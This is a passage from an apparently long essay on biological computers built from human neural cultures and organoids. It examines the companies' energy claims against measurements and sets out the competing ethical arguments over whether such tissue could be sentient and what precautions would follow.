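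That condition will be hard to meet for dementia, which mostly affects old people. The neurons in current biological computers are closer to those of a fetus. The New York Times (2025) reported that in organoids kept alive since 2018 by Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, the neurons resembled those of a kindergarten child even after five years. Such young tissue is a better match for autism and other conditions that begin before birth.

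### Ethicists inside the laboratory

Smirnova and colleagues expect success to create ethical problems, because the better a model of the human brain becomes, the more it raises the concerns that led scientists to use a model. They call this the Greely dilemma. They say they aim to recreate only functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness.

Their answer is "embedded ethics", in which ethicists join the research team and discuss problems with the scientists as the work goes on. An ethicist sits in on every meeting in Hartung's laboratory, according to Spichak (2026) in *Biocomputing*. An ethicist who sees results every week can raise a worry while an experiment is still an idea, whereas an outside committee usually sees only the proposals that scientists send it. Smirnova told Agarwal that she is also working on review boards and protocols modelled on those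 for animal research. These might limit how old an organoid may become or what experiments it may undergo.

According to the plan, embedded ethics has no mechanism of its own for finding out what the public values, and ethicists cannot supply this on everyone else's behalf. To fill this gap, it proposes a three-way exchange in which researchers describe possible uses, ethicists analyse them and members of the public judge them. Independence is another problem, because the ethicists' job is to identify, discuss and analyse issues, while the scientists they work beside every day decide whether to go ahead. Hartung himself thinks the field is still "so far away" from producing anything ethicists need to worry about.

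### The companies in late 2026

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a box that holds a neural culture on a chip together with the equipment that warms it, feeds it and filters its waste. Agarwal gave the price as $35,000 in July 2025. Buyers grow their own cells. Other customers use the company's cultures over the internet through its Cortical Cloud service, or pay the company to run the whole experiment.

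In March 2026 the company opened what it calls a Bio Data Centre in Melbourne, with 120 CL1 units. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reports about 200,000 cells per unit, which agrees with the count from Zhou's team. The site would then hold about 24 million neurons, roughly a third as many as one mouse brain, in 120 separate dishes. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive, described much of the work as plumbing. Staff replace the tubing every five to six months, though Chong said the company had kept cells alive for 500 days.

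The Singapore site is much smaller than some headlines suggested. DayOne, a data centre operator that is providing capital, announced the plan with Cortical Labs in March. It starts with a single rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. The partners may later move to one of DayOne's commercial data centres and expand in phases to as many as 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approval. The university's medical school showed the working rack to about 80 guests on 6 August (NUS Medicine, 2026). Chong had hoped the larger site would begin to take shape around September, but in August Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* still described the expansion as conditional.

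Cortical Labs makes two cases for its product. Chong told Information Age that biological computing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" and suggested using it in drones and robots. In Singapore he said it supplements AI where data is scarce, and named drug discovery, cybersecurity and fraud detection among the areas to explore. But the press release for the Melbourne site offered the Australian government "a practical alternative to energy-intensive AI expansion", and on its website the company promises systems that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". The more modest case, that the technology supplements existing computing, is much easier to defend. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) put the technology "years or decades" from challenging mainstream computing.

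FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids. Its founders, Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter, first tried to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks. They turned to living neurons because progress was slow and the software used a lot of energy. Since 2023 outside researchers have been able to run experiments remotely on the company's Neuroplatform. Agarwal reported a price of $1,000 a month, and nine universities have had free access. Each organoid sits on eight electrodes, and customers write Python code to stimulate it and record the response. They can also expose it to dopamine or serotonin. Kyle Wedgwood at the University of Exeter uses the platform to look for ways to restore memory disrupted by diseases such as Alzheimer's.

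Other builders are less established. Feng Guo's group at Indiana University, which built an organoid system called Brainoware, has made phone-sized devices that each link about six organoids, and hopes to scale up to hundreds. Biological Black Box, a company in Baltimore, says it is building "a new computing life form", but this slogan is not evidence of a working computer. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have invested millions of dollars in organoid computing, according to *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of a November 2025 news report.

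### What a CL1 does with 23 watts

The energy claim can now be checked against measurements. Zhou and colleagues logged the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days of typical cloud work. The median was 22.7 watts, and 99% of the readings were at or below 25.5. These figures cover the hardware that keeps the culture alive and exchanges signals with it. Chong had quoted 30 watts, so the company did not understate the power use. The report in Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* that the machine uses less energy than a calculator is plainly wrong, since a pocket calculator can run on a small solar cell.

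A CL1 therefore draws about as much power as a human brain, though it has far fewer neurons to show for it.

| | Human brain | CL1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 W | 22.7 W (median) |
| Neurons | 86 billion | About 200,000 |
| Power per neuron | 0.23 billionths of a watt | 0.11 thousandths of a watt |
| Life support | Not counted (the whole body uses about 100 W) | Counted, except for the months of growing the cells |
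| Work done | Runs a body, speaks, plans, learns a trade | In Zhou's task, picks one of three moves on a six-by-six grid |

The CL1 uses about 490,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain, and almost all of it goes to the machinery around the neurons. If its 200,000 neurons each consume as much as the average neuron in a brain, together they need about 47 millionths of a watt.

The zebrafish larva is a closer match, with something like 100,000 neurons. It catches moving prey and, by Smirnova's figure, uses less than a two-hundred-millionth of the CL1's power. The difference is due partly to the CL1's hardware and partly to how the neurons are wired. The fish has evolved circuits for hunting, while a dish of neurons starts without them.

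The energy for a whole task is a better test than power alone. In one of Zhou's experiments, a culture played five rounds of 30 moves with two-minute rests in between. At the faster of the good settings each move took six seconds, so the session lasted 1,380 seconds and used

22.7 W × 1,380 s ≈ 31,000 J

For comparison, Zhou's team trained a small software network with eight units in its hidden layer. Their longest runs lasted 1,000 rounds, or 30,000 moves, which would probably take an ordinary laptop about a minute. At 50 watts, that is about 3,000 joules, a tenth of what the culture used. This is a rough estimate, but it would have to be more than ten times too low to reverse the result. A three-line rule (turn left, turn right or go forward, according to the smell) would need no training.

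The cultures made better use of data. The software network needed at least four times as many rounds to match what the best-tuned cultures achieved in five. This is the builders' best evidence for efficiency, and it fits Chong's argument about sparse data, though a factor of four on a toy task is far less than a factor of a million.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim to have shown that neurons are more energy-efficient than silicon. They reject comparisons in flops because neurons do not do arithmetic and nobody knows how much computing they perform. Kagan is an author of both their paper and the 2023 programme, which uses an estimate of one exaflop for the brain to support its headline ratio. Zhou's team does note that a workstation with a graphics processor draws around 600 watts, but such a workstation can also do far more.

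The data centre figures raise the same difficulty, because low power use makes a machine efficient only if it does a worthwhile amount of work. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that Cortical Labs puts a full rack at 800 to 1,000 watts, while a dense rack of AI hardware can exceed 100,000 watts. Stan also notes that the partners' announcement of the Singapore prototype gave no energy figures.

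The builders could reasonably reply that the overhead is temporary, since a pump and a heater for 200,000 neurons might serve many more. If a 22.7-watt box could support the programme's target of ten million cells, the power per neuron would fall fifty-fold, but it would still be about 10,000 times the brain's. To match the brain, the box would have to sustain nearly 100 billion neurons. The energy argument therefore depends on tissue that nobody yet knows how to grow, and on being able to train that tissue to do something useful.

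### Objections from organoid scientists

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who grow the same tissue. Sergiu Pașca, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that the publicity far exceeded what the results supported and that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He and others developed organoids to study disease. His group used them to show how Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes a form of autism, makes some neurons connect wrongly, and found a drug that corrected the error in organoids. In November 2025, he expected to treat a first patient in early 2026.

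Scientists in this position have a lot to lose if the public comes to believe that laboratories are building minds. The report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted describes the computing goal as a "rather unwelcome development" for the field's pioneers, who fear that inflated claims could backfire. Restrictions aimed at organoid computers might also affect Pașca's kind of research, which uses much the same methods. The critics do not point to a medical project that has already suffered, but they were concerned enough to discuss the risk at a meeting that Pașca hosted at Asilomar in California that month. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) has a section on hype and sensationalism, and names better communication with the public as one of three urgent needs.

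The programme's founders anticipated part of this complaint. In their 2023 article, they warned that words such as "intelligence" and "sentience" do not carry over directly from people to simple cell cultures, and said that they use them only for basic underlying functions. Pașca objects to using such words at all, so the warning does not answer his objection. The founders have a better reply based on medical research, because electrodes that wrap around an organoid and channels that keep its core alive would be as useful for studying autism as for building a computer.

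Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The New York Times that the attempt to match silicon-based AI with organoids is "fundamentally misguided". Neurons evolved for particular biological jobs, and he does not believe that brains are flexible enough to serve as all-purpose computers. Guo, asked about the problem of organoids dying, called such things "typical engineering problems". But keeping organoids alive would not address Zador's objection, which would apply even to tissue that never died. A more direct response would be to give up on an all-purpose computer and look for narrow jobs that suit neurons, as Chong proposes with robots.

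The builders also disagree about how far off success is. Jordan told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today", though he sees training as the biggest challenge. Smirnova says that cellular computers are nowhere near the reliability or scale that mainstream computing needs. Hartung expects part of the benefit to come from engineers who copy the brain's methods in electronic hardware. He thinks a system that really learns might take several years to train, as a person does, which would limit its uses. If so, a culture would have to live several times longer than the 500 days Chong reports. Arlotta's seven-year-old organoids suggest that neural tissue can last that long, but nobody has spent those years trying to train them.

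## The case that present systems have no moral status

Most scientists who study neural organoids doubt that any existing one can feel. *Neural organoids*, a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, describes a "broad scientific consensus" that current models are too simple for sentience. Sceptics rarely claim to have proved this. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) say they have found strong reasons to doubt that organoids are conscious but have not ruled it out.

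Sceptics who argue that present systems have no moral status because they feel nothing also assume that moral status requires sentience, which is contested.

### The wrong architecture

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, said of brain organoids, "Whatever else they are, they aren't brains" (Undark, *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, 2026). He thinks they are too small and, more importantly, have the wrong architecture.

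The anatomical version of the argument goes like this:

1. In mammals, consciousness depends on loops between the thalamus and the cortex, in a brain whose regions do different jobs.
2. Present cultures and organoids have neither the loops nor the regions.
3. So present cultures and organoids are very unlikely to be conscious.

The Asilomar Conference's report gives organoids' lack of connections between the thalamus and the cortex as a main reason to doubt that they are conscious. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that passes most signals from the senses to the cortex, and the cortex sends signals back. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, lists other gaps. An organoid's cells do not fully mature, and its upper cortical layers do not expand as they do in a human fetus.

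Most leading theories of consciousness rely on brain anatomy that organoids lack. According to global workspace theory, for example, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a network centred on the frontal and parietal lobes, which organoids do not have. Kosik allows one possible but "dubious" exception, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a unified whole.

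The argument is weakest where it relies on the small number of neurons. The Asilomar report says that organoids can now contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee's brain does, and that scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. A fruit fly can fly, court and learn with about 140,000 neurons, fewer than a CL1 holds. If insects feel anything, a low neuron count cannot rule out feeling in an organoid. Insects also have no thalamus or cortex, so the first premise may describe only how mammals come to be conscious.

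But a high neuron count is not evidence of feeling either. The human cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and most neuroscientists think it contributes little or nothing to consciousness. A bee's neurons form specialised circuits that combine sight, smell and touch and control its body. The comparison with bees therefore weakens the argument from size but leaves the argument from organisation mostly intact.

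Assembloids make the second premise harder to defend. In a 2019 study that Croxford and Bayne cite, Yangfei Xiang's team fused thalamus-like organoids with cortex-like ones, and each kind grew fibres into the other, forming connections in both directions. More recently, researchers built a four-part assembloid that includes both kinds of tissue. These connections still lack most of the organisation found in a real brain, where the thalamus sends signals from the eyes, ears and skin to separate areas of a layered cortex.

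Most assembloids join only two to four organoids. Greely isn't worried yet, but he told Undark that an assembloid made from 20 organoids "could be about the size of a mouse brain", and he has little doubt that mice feel pain. If each organoid had two million neurons, 20 would have 40 million, more than half as many as a mouse brain.

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that sceptics mistake temporary engineering limits for permanent ones. They note that gene activity in organoids resembles that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks, and that the connections between thalamus and cortex form in a fetus between weeks 24 and 28. They think anyone who denies that consciousness will emerge as organoids mature should explain why this one function would not develop.

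That is a reasonable challenge to predictions about the future, but it is less relevant to present tissue. Gene activity shows how mature the cells are, not how they connect, and Kosik had already warned against matching a small piece of tissue to a stage of fetal development. Wood and colleagues also limit their claim to organoids and assembloids with several brain regions, which are much closer to a fetal brain than a flat layer of neurons on a chip is.

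The structural argument therefore works well for the flat cultures in today's biological computers. It will become weaker for assembloids if researchers get more parts to organise themselves as they do in a brain.

### No senses, no action and no body

Croxford and Bayne want an argument that does not depend on choosing among the 22 theories of consciousness that one review counted. They discuss "disembodied" organoids, which have no sensory input and no way to act:

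1. Only a brain that has had a body, and has sensed and acted on the world, has a real chance of being conscious.
2. A disembodied organoid has never had a body or interacted with the world.
3. So a disembodied organoid has no real chance of being conscious.

Croxford and Bayne support the first premise with evidence about how brains develop. A child born with cataracts in both eyes will have permanently impaired sight if surgeons remove them only after the age of ten. An adult who develops cataracts can have surgery decades later and see normally at once, because the adult's brain received the input it needed while it was wiring itself for sight. Croxford and Bayne think consciousness probably depends on a similar history of input during development.

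As far as anyone knows, every brain that can dream has already spent a long time in a body, so dreams are not a clear counterexample, even though a sleeping brain produces experiences with very little input. Croxford and Bayne admit that supporters of integrated information theory, and people who think the mind is separate from the body, have no reason to accept their premise.

Croxford and Bayne's second argument is about representation. Many theories hold that only a system that represents things can be conscious, and a pattern represents something only if a system uses it to do so. Seaweed on a beach may happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone reads it as one. Croxford and Bayne think it very unlikely that anything in a disembodied organoid uses the organoid's activity to represent anything. They say that people who accept such theories should worry more about laptops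 and self-driving cars than about organoids.

Neither argument was developed for biological computers. Croxford and Bayne say that an organoid connected to a robot or a computer could satisfy both constraints, and that there may be a strong case for precaution in making and using one. Whether their reasoning applies to DishBrain or the CL1 depends on whether a game can substitute for a body.

A game can provide some of what a body provides, since the Pong cultures received input, acted on the game and got feedback. At one point Croxford and Bayne ask for neural states that have adapted either to regulating a body or to tracking an environment. A culture that improves at Pong might meet the second condition to a small degree.

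The Pong-playing culture doesn't meet the first condition, because the equipment controls the temperature and nutrients, and playing well does nothing to keep the neurons alive. Zhou's team also grew its neurons for months before testing them on the game, so the neurons formed their early connections without any senses. Each Pong session lasted only 20 minutes.

Kosik is skeptical of claims that cultures learn. If their firing only mirrors the input, he argues, calling it perception is like saying that a camera has vision. But he thinks a closed loop could let tissue update its own circuitry, and that people might take the possibility of consciousness more seriously if organoids had robotic attachments and more brain-like circuits.

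The embodiment argument cannot cover all biological computers, because engineers could supply much of what a game lacks. Potter and DeMarse gave rat neurons robot bodies more than 20 years ago, and a future device could make the tissue's nutrient supply depend on its behaviour. The argument is strongest for reservoir computing, where only a program outside the dish uses the tissue's activity.

A related argument is that whole animals are conscious and their parts are not, so it is a mistake to attribute experience to brain tissue alone. This would apply to any device made from a piece of neural tissue, however large. Wood and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this "mereological fallacy" by the philosopher of mind Matthew Owen and two colleagues. But an organoid grown from stem cells was never part of an animal's brain, and the argument is incomplete without an account of what would make a new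 kind of system a whole.

### Nothing that could feel good or bad

If moral status requires sentience, any dim experience a culture had would matter only if it could be pleasant or unpleasant. Present tissue seems to lack the parts for that, such as the nociceptors (nerve endings that respond to damage) found in many animals and the circuits that combine their signals with other information.

*Neural Organoids* (2026), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, points out that cortical organoids have no nociceptors. They also do not combine information from different senses or behave in ways that could reveal pain. Because they have no means of detecting harm and no body to protect, it is hard to see how any state could feel good or bad to them.

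In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan instead said that asking whether the neurons like the game is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Learning software adjusts itself to get higher scores. The feedback in Doom followed the same principle as in Pong. Kagan added that the system is less complex than an insect.

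In the journal article, bacteria also illustrate that approach and avoidance can occur without any feeling. Phenol attracts *E. coli* and repels *Salmonella*, but this gives no reason to think that one enjoys it and the other suffers.

Kagan's comparison, like the gel that got better at Pong, shows that learning alone does not establish feeling in any biological computer, however advanced. But it is not evidence that feeling is absent. An engineer could describe a rat that learns to avoid electric shocks in the same way, with a negative score for each shock, and the shocks would still hurt the rat. Unlike the software, the rat has living neurons organised into a brain. A culture has living neurons without that organisation, so Kagan also needs the structural argument.

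The argument that these systems lack the parts needed for feeling applies only to today's tissue. The four-part assembloid models the pathway that carries touch and pain signals, and FinalSpark's customers can expose organoids to dopamine, which helps brains learn from rewards. Neither the pathway nor the dopamine is enough to show that the tissue feels anything. Dopamine's effect depends on the circuit it reaches, and in the retina it helps the eye adjust to bright light.

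### How likely sentience would have to be

These arguments leave some doubt, so sceptics also need a rule for when doubt should limit research. *Neural Organoids* proposes allowing restrictions only once a given type of organoid has a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" of generating experiences that feel good or bad.

The article's proposal requires evidence that sentience is a realistic prospect. It is not enough that nobody can rule out sentience in an organoid, because on some theories the same is true of a thermostat. The article concludes that present organoids fall below this threshold because of their limited size, complexity and blood supply, and that they are unlikely to reach it in the near to medium term.

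Working circuits between thalamus and cortex would be one warning sign. If more than one theory of consciousness linked such signs to feeling, the case for restrictions would be stronger, and researchers would have to justify continuing the work.

Croxford and Bayne set a similar standard, "reasonable suspicion". They would take precautions only if consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that most experts share. Newborn babies, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals meet this standard. They think disembodied organoids do not, even though integrated information theory may allow for consciousness in some of them. They argue that people who would restrict research on that basis should also take precautions with thermostats.

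A threshold like this avoids restricting research because of a mere logical possibility, but "non-trivial" is vague. A one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering might seem negligible for one dish but not for thousands. Supporters of precaution would act on weaker evidence.

The journal article calls existing neural measures unreliable for organoids because the theories behind them assume a brain with distinct regions. An organoid could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing, and failing to find signs of feeling would be weak evidence that it has none. Kreitmair (2023) argues more generally in *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* that what people can know about an organoid's consciousness is not enough to determine what protection it should have.

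The proposal also judges organoids by type, which may overlook the effects of connecting them to a computer. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a computer connection that lets tissue interact with its surroundings is one factor that may affect the likelihood of sentience. The same cortical organoid might be well below the threshold in an incubator but closer to it after months in a closed loop. A better rule would consider the tissue, its connections and its training together.

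### Whether speculation crowds out nearer problems

In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate about consciousness gets too much attention, and that regulators and ethicists should spend their limited time first on harms for which there is evidence. Kyle Wedgwood, one of the paper's four authors, uses FinalSpark's platform in his own research.

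They sort risks into three groups. "Observed" risks, such as contaminated cell lines and biased algorithms, have already occurred in related fields. "Plausible" risks are credible but have not yet occurred in systems that combine organoids with AI. For example, software designed to increase spikes could keep stimulating the tissue, because the pulses can look like spikes in recordings. They class consciousness as only "possible", with no evidence for or against it.

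They blame the imbalance on hype, on how easy it is to picture a conscious "mini-brain", and on worries carried over from debates about advanced AI. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* (Presley, Samsa and Dubljević, 2022) offers some support, finding that 61% of sampled articles mentioned artificial consciousness, while 8% mentioned control of the technology and 5% mentioned ownership. These figures show what interests journalists, but they don't show that consciousness displaces other topics, because some of the articles might never have appeared without the consciousness angle.

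Researchers already study pieces of brain that surgeons have removed from people and animals. People generally assume that these pieces are not conscious and have no moral status, even though they can be much larger than organoids and have mature cells and perhaps traces of memories. Harris and colleagues also argue that it would therefore be odd to worry more about a smaller and less developed organoid.

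It is fair to ask for consistency, but the general view that removed tissue has no moral status is an assumption, and someone could consistently worry about both the tissue and the computers. The comparison also leaves out the closed loop, since tissue removed in an operation doesn't normally spend months receiving feedback on its own activity.

Harris and colleagues leave the question open. They call the usual embodiment arguments "too simplistic", and say that concern about consciousness would justify action if several indicators all suggested that a system had morally relevant capacities. Until then, they want ethicists to put more effort into protecting animals that clearly can suffer.

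Some laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumour cells. The Nuffield Council cites an estimate that one mouse yields 6.3 millilitres of Matrigel, enough to grow 64 to 192 organoids.

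## The case for precaution while consciousness is uncertain

Supporters of precaution mostly agree with the sceptics that today's cultures and organoids probably feel nothing. But they want protection to begin before anyone proves that such tissue can feel, because proof may never come. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, develops a detailed version of this view in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which applies the same framework to patients with brain injuries, fetuses, animals, AI and neural organoids.

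One of his cases is Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she said that the suction through her mouth had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

People who treat a feeling being as if it felt nothing can do it terrible harm without meaning to. Birch leans towards caution because he thinks the harm from the opposite mistake, protecting something that feels nothing, is often much less serious and easier to control. Bainbridge's case shows how bad the first mistake can be, but it is weak evidence of how likely that mistake is with a dish of neurons, because she had a whole human brain that had been conscious for 26 years.

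### When a being becomes a sentience candidate

Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the being. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to work out what might harm the being and what precautions would help. An "investigation priority" doesn't meet both conditions, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people already treat it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

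To decide what counts as realistic, Birch looks for agreement among scientists who favour different theories. He thinks they can at least agree on which positions deserve to be taken seriously, and he lists five:

| What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates, for example in the prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex | Mammals |
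| The neocortex, or another structure that does the same job | Mammals, birds and possibly others |
| Deep brain mechanisms centred on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem | Vertebrates |
| The same mechanisms, or another structure that does the same job | Vertebrates, insects and possibly others |

The list leaves out views with too little evidence, such as that a spinal cord can feel by itself or that only language users can feel. A being can become a candidate if it has a realistic chance of being sentient under just one of the five positions. Adult insects qualify because some of their brain structures may serve the same function as the midbrain. An organoid does not qualify merely by having as many neurons as a bee, since Birch gives little weight to neuron counts.

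### The brainstem rule

Supporters of all five positions can agree that a human brain without a working midbrain is not conscious. Some think the midbrain itself produces experience, while others think it only enables experience, as a power cable lets a computer run without doing any of the computing. Doctors already rely on this agreement when they remove organs from patients whose brains have died.

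Present organoids have no working brainstem, so Birch does not count them as candidates for sentience. He would count one, however small, if it grew or connected to a functioning brainstem that regulated arousal and led to cycles of sleep and waking. In one experiment he describes, researchers kept organoids for up to a year and placed them beside spinal cord and muscle from a mouse. The organoids grew connections into the spinal cord and made the muscle contract. Birch thinks that if someone repeated this with a whole living mouse brainstem, consistency would push people towards treating the result as a candidate.

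An artificial brainstem would also count, which matters for biological computers. It would have to do the midbrain's main jobs, such as registering the tissue's needs, selecting the most urgent, coordinating a response and regulating arousal. A CL1 maintains its culture regardless of what the neurons do, so it is closer to an incubator than a midbrain. A hybrid system might come closer to a midbrain if its software monitored the tissue's condition, switched it between active and quiet periods and adjusted its firing accordingly. Engineers might build such a system just to make cultures last longer or learn faster.

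The rule describes one way to become a candidate, and Birch leaves room for others. An earlier, broader proposal in Birch and Browning's *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (2021) would regulate research on any organoid with structures that are sufficient for conscious experience according to a credible theory, even one with few supporters and fairly weak evidence. Their warning signs include a discernible thalamus as well as a midbrain. They believed the technology had not reached this point, but Xiang's 2019 assembloids included thalamus-like tissue. Taken literally, the 2021 proposal might therefore cover some assembloids that already exist. The brainstem rule requires a working function, which makes it narrower and easier to apply.

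### What proportionate precaution requires

Once something is a candidate, Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to put it at risk of suffering without considering precautions. This does not settle what the precautions should be, and people might reasonably decide to do nothing. He proposes four tests. Suppose that a laboratory has grown an organoid with a working brainstem and the government is considering a ban:

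1. Is a ban permissible in principle, or would it violate a basic right or a deeply held moral value?
2. Is it adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible measure can?
3. Is it reasonably necessary, or does it impose costs beyond what an adequate response needs?
4. Is it consistent with how society handles similar risks?

A ban on this one type of organoid might pass, but a ban on all organoid research would fail the third test because most organoids carry no comparable risk. The fourth test makes even the narrow ban debatable, since the law allows experiments on mice, and almost everyone accepts that mice can suffer. If the organoid could replace some of those mice, a ban might increase suffering.

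Birch wants a citizens' panel, ideally with at least 150 members, to apply the tests. Scientists would explain how likely each harm is, and the citizens would judge how much risk is acceptable. Elected politicians would then adopt, change or reject the panel's recommendation. Birch wants citizens to make this judgment because he thinks experts in neuroscience or ethics have no special authority to weigh a possible harm to an organoid against a possible treatment for dementia.

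### Koplin and Savulescu's graded limits

In 2019, the ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argued that people can be reasonably confident that an organoid has no consciousness until it resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. They held that research on organoids before that stage needs no extra regulation. For organoids that might be sentient, they favoured limits like those on animal experiments, with more protection for organoids that may have greater interests.

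A laboratory could apply such a rule without waiting for a theory of consciousness, but the 20-week line is questionable. Birch and Browning point out that the first fibres from the thalamus reach the layer beneath the developing cortex at about 12 weeks, and that other researchers have proposed treating fetuses as potentially sentient from then. Because nobody knows when a fetus begins to feel, Birch and Browning would rather look for signs of sentience in organoids directly than adopt a limit of 12 or 20 weeks, and they would use the results to improve policy on fetuses.

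A timetable based on fetal development suits biological computers even less, since a flat culture is not arranged like a fetal brain of any age. Feedback from a video game also gives the culture a kind of input that a fetus doesn't receive.

### Acting before the theories are settled

In *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) argue that if it is uncertain whether organoids are conscious, and treating them as unconscious may harm them, people should treat them as conscious. They therefore set aside whether organoids are conscious and ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have.

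Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues explain in *Beyond consciousness* that under integrated information theory, existing organoids that fire in synchrony may have a primitive form of consciousness, while under theories that require a body, they have none.

The "as if" rule need not be very restrictive. Kataoka and colleagues say that the moral importance of consciousness without pleasure or pain is unclear, and that consciousness in an organoid would not automatically justify a ban.

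The second question may be as hard as the first. Kataoka and colleagues mention that assembloids, which can combine brain regions in unnatural ways, might have experiences unlike any that people know. A laboratory could then assume that its tissue was conscious and still not know what to avoid. Birch's definition avoids this problem by requiring enough evidence to design precautions. Kataoka and colleagues also limit the "as if" rule to cases where there is a reasonable basis for thinking that the organoid is conscious and where wrongly denying its consciousness would be worse than wrongly assuming it.

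### Why training in a closed loop might matter

An organoid grown to study disease usually has no task to perform. A neural computer running in a closed loop has part of the interaction with the world that sceptics say organoids lack, and people also send its tissue a signal meant to make it stop doing something.

Milford and colleagues base their warning on the free energy principle, the theory DishBrain's makers used to explain its learning. Mark Solms and Karl Friston apply a version of this principle to consciousness, in which a rise in uncertainty feels unpleasant and a fall feels pleasant. If their version is right, and the system is complex enough to be conscious, the noise it learns from after each miss would also be unpleasant, and suffering would be part of the training method.

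They also compare DishBrain with four conditions for suffering proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes the experience its own, has preferences that events can frustrate, and cannot distance itself from the bad experience.

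Milford and colleagues find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but they also find nothing that rules out suffering in systems of this kind. Their argument that DishBrain has a self-model is weak. They reason that self-models probably help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and that DishBrain adapts. But the gel that improved at Pong also adapts, and hardly anyone would say it has a model of itself. The whole argument also depends on one disputed theory, so it carries little weight for anyone who attributes DishBrain's learning to ordinary plasticity.

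Milford and colleagues report that Kagan and his co-authors had rejected this kind of precaution in a separate commentary. Kagan's group argued that a ban would be undesirable and perhaps unethical because of the research's potential benefits, and warned against "slippery slope rhetoric" so early on. Milford and colleagues contrast this with a post in which Cortical Labs announced, "we don't know what we're making". They allow for the usual exaggeration in publicity, but think the statement is plausible and supports caution.

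In 2023 Kagan, DishBrain's chief developer, published an ethical framework in *Biotechnology Advances* with five co-authors, including Savulescu and Sawai, two ethicists who had written in favour of precaution with organoids. In the press release, Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, co-author Tamra Lysaght says that even human-like intelligence in a biological computer would not necessarily give it moral status. The paper follows the 18th-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer rather than whether they can reason.

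The framework starts from foreseeable uses, including research on epilepsy and dementia. Most current cell lines come from people of European descent, and drug tests could also use cells from people of more varied ancestry. These uses make it hard to separate medical organoids from computing cultures, because a device that plays Pong can also test a drug. The uses differ in purpose, and therefore in the benefit that might justify a risk.

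### How the numbers change the risk: an illustration

The following figures are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates of real risk. Imagine a site with 1,000 units, the size that the Singapore project may eventually reach. If each culture lasts six months, the site uses 2,000 cultures a year. The expected number of sentient cultures is

N × p

where N is the number of cultures and p is the credence, or degree of belief, that a culture of this type is sentient. With a credence of one in a thousand, the expected number is two a year. With one in a million, it is 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

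The cultures come from similar cells and go through similar training, so most likely either nearly all of them are sentient or none are. A credence of one in a thousand is then closer to a 99.9% chance that none are sentient and a 0.1% chance that all 2,000 are. The expected number is two, but that does not mean two dishes are probably sentient. The similarity also makes research on a few dishes especially valuable, because its findings would probably apply to the whole site.

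The number of sentient cultures is also not the amount of suffering. For that, the calculation needs two more factors:

expected distress = N × p × h × i

Here h is the number of hours each culture spends receiving feedback after errors, and i is the intensity of the experience, where 1 means distress as bad as that of a mouse in moderate pain. Suppose h is 100.

| Credence | Expected sentient cultures a year | Expected distress if i = 1 | Expected distress if i = 0.01 |
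|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2 | 200 hours | 2 hours |
| One in a million | 0.002 | 12 minutes | 7 seconds |

The largest figure is 100,000 times the smallest, though the site and its work are the same. Intensity, which nobody can measure, accounts for a factor of 100 of that difference. If the cultures had experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, i would be zero and so would the expected distress, even if every culture were conscious. If the experiences were worse than the mouse's, all the figures would rise.

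Birch would not let a calculation like this decide policy. He argues that people don't agree on the probabilities in these cases, or on a common unit for comparing an organoid's suffering with a medical benefit. The example still shows what someone has to assume before calling the risk large or small.

### Tiny probabilities

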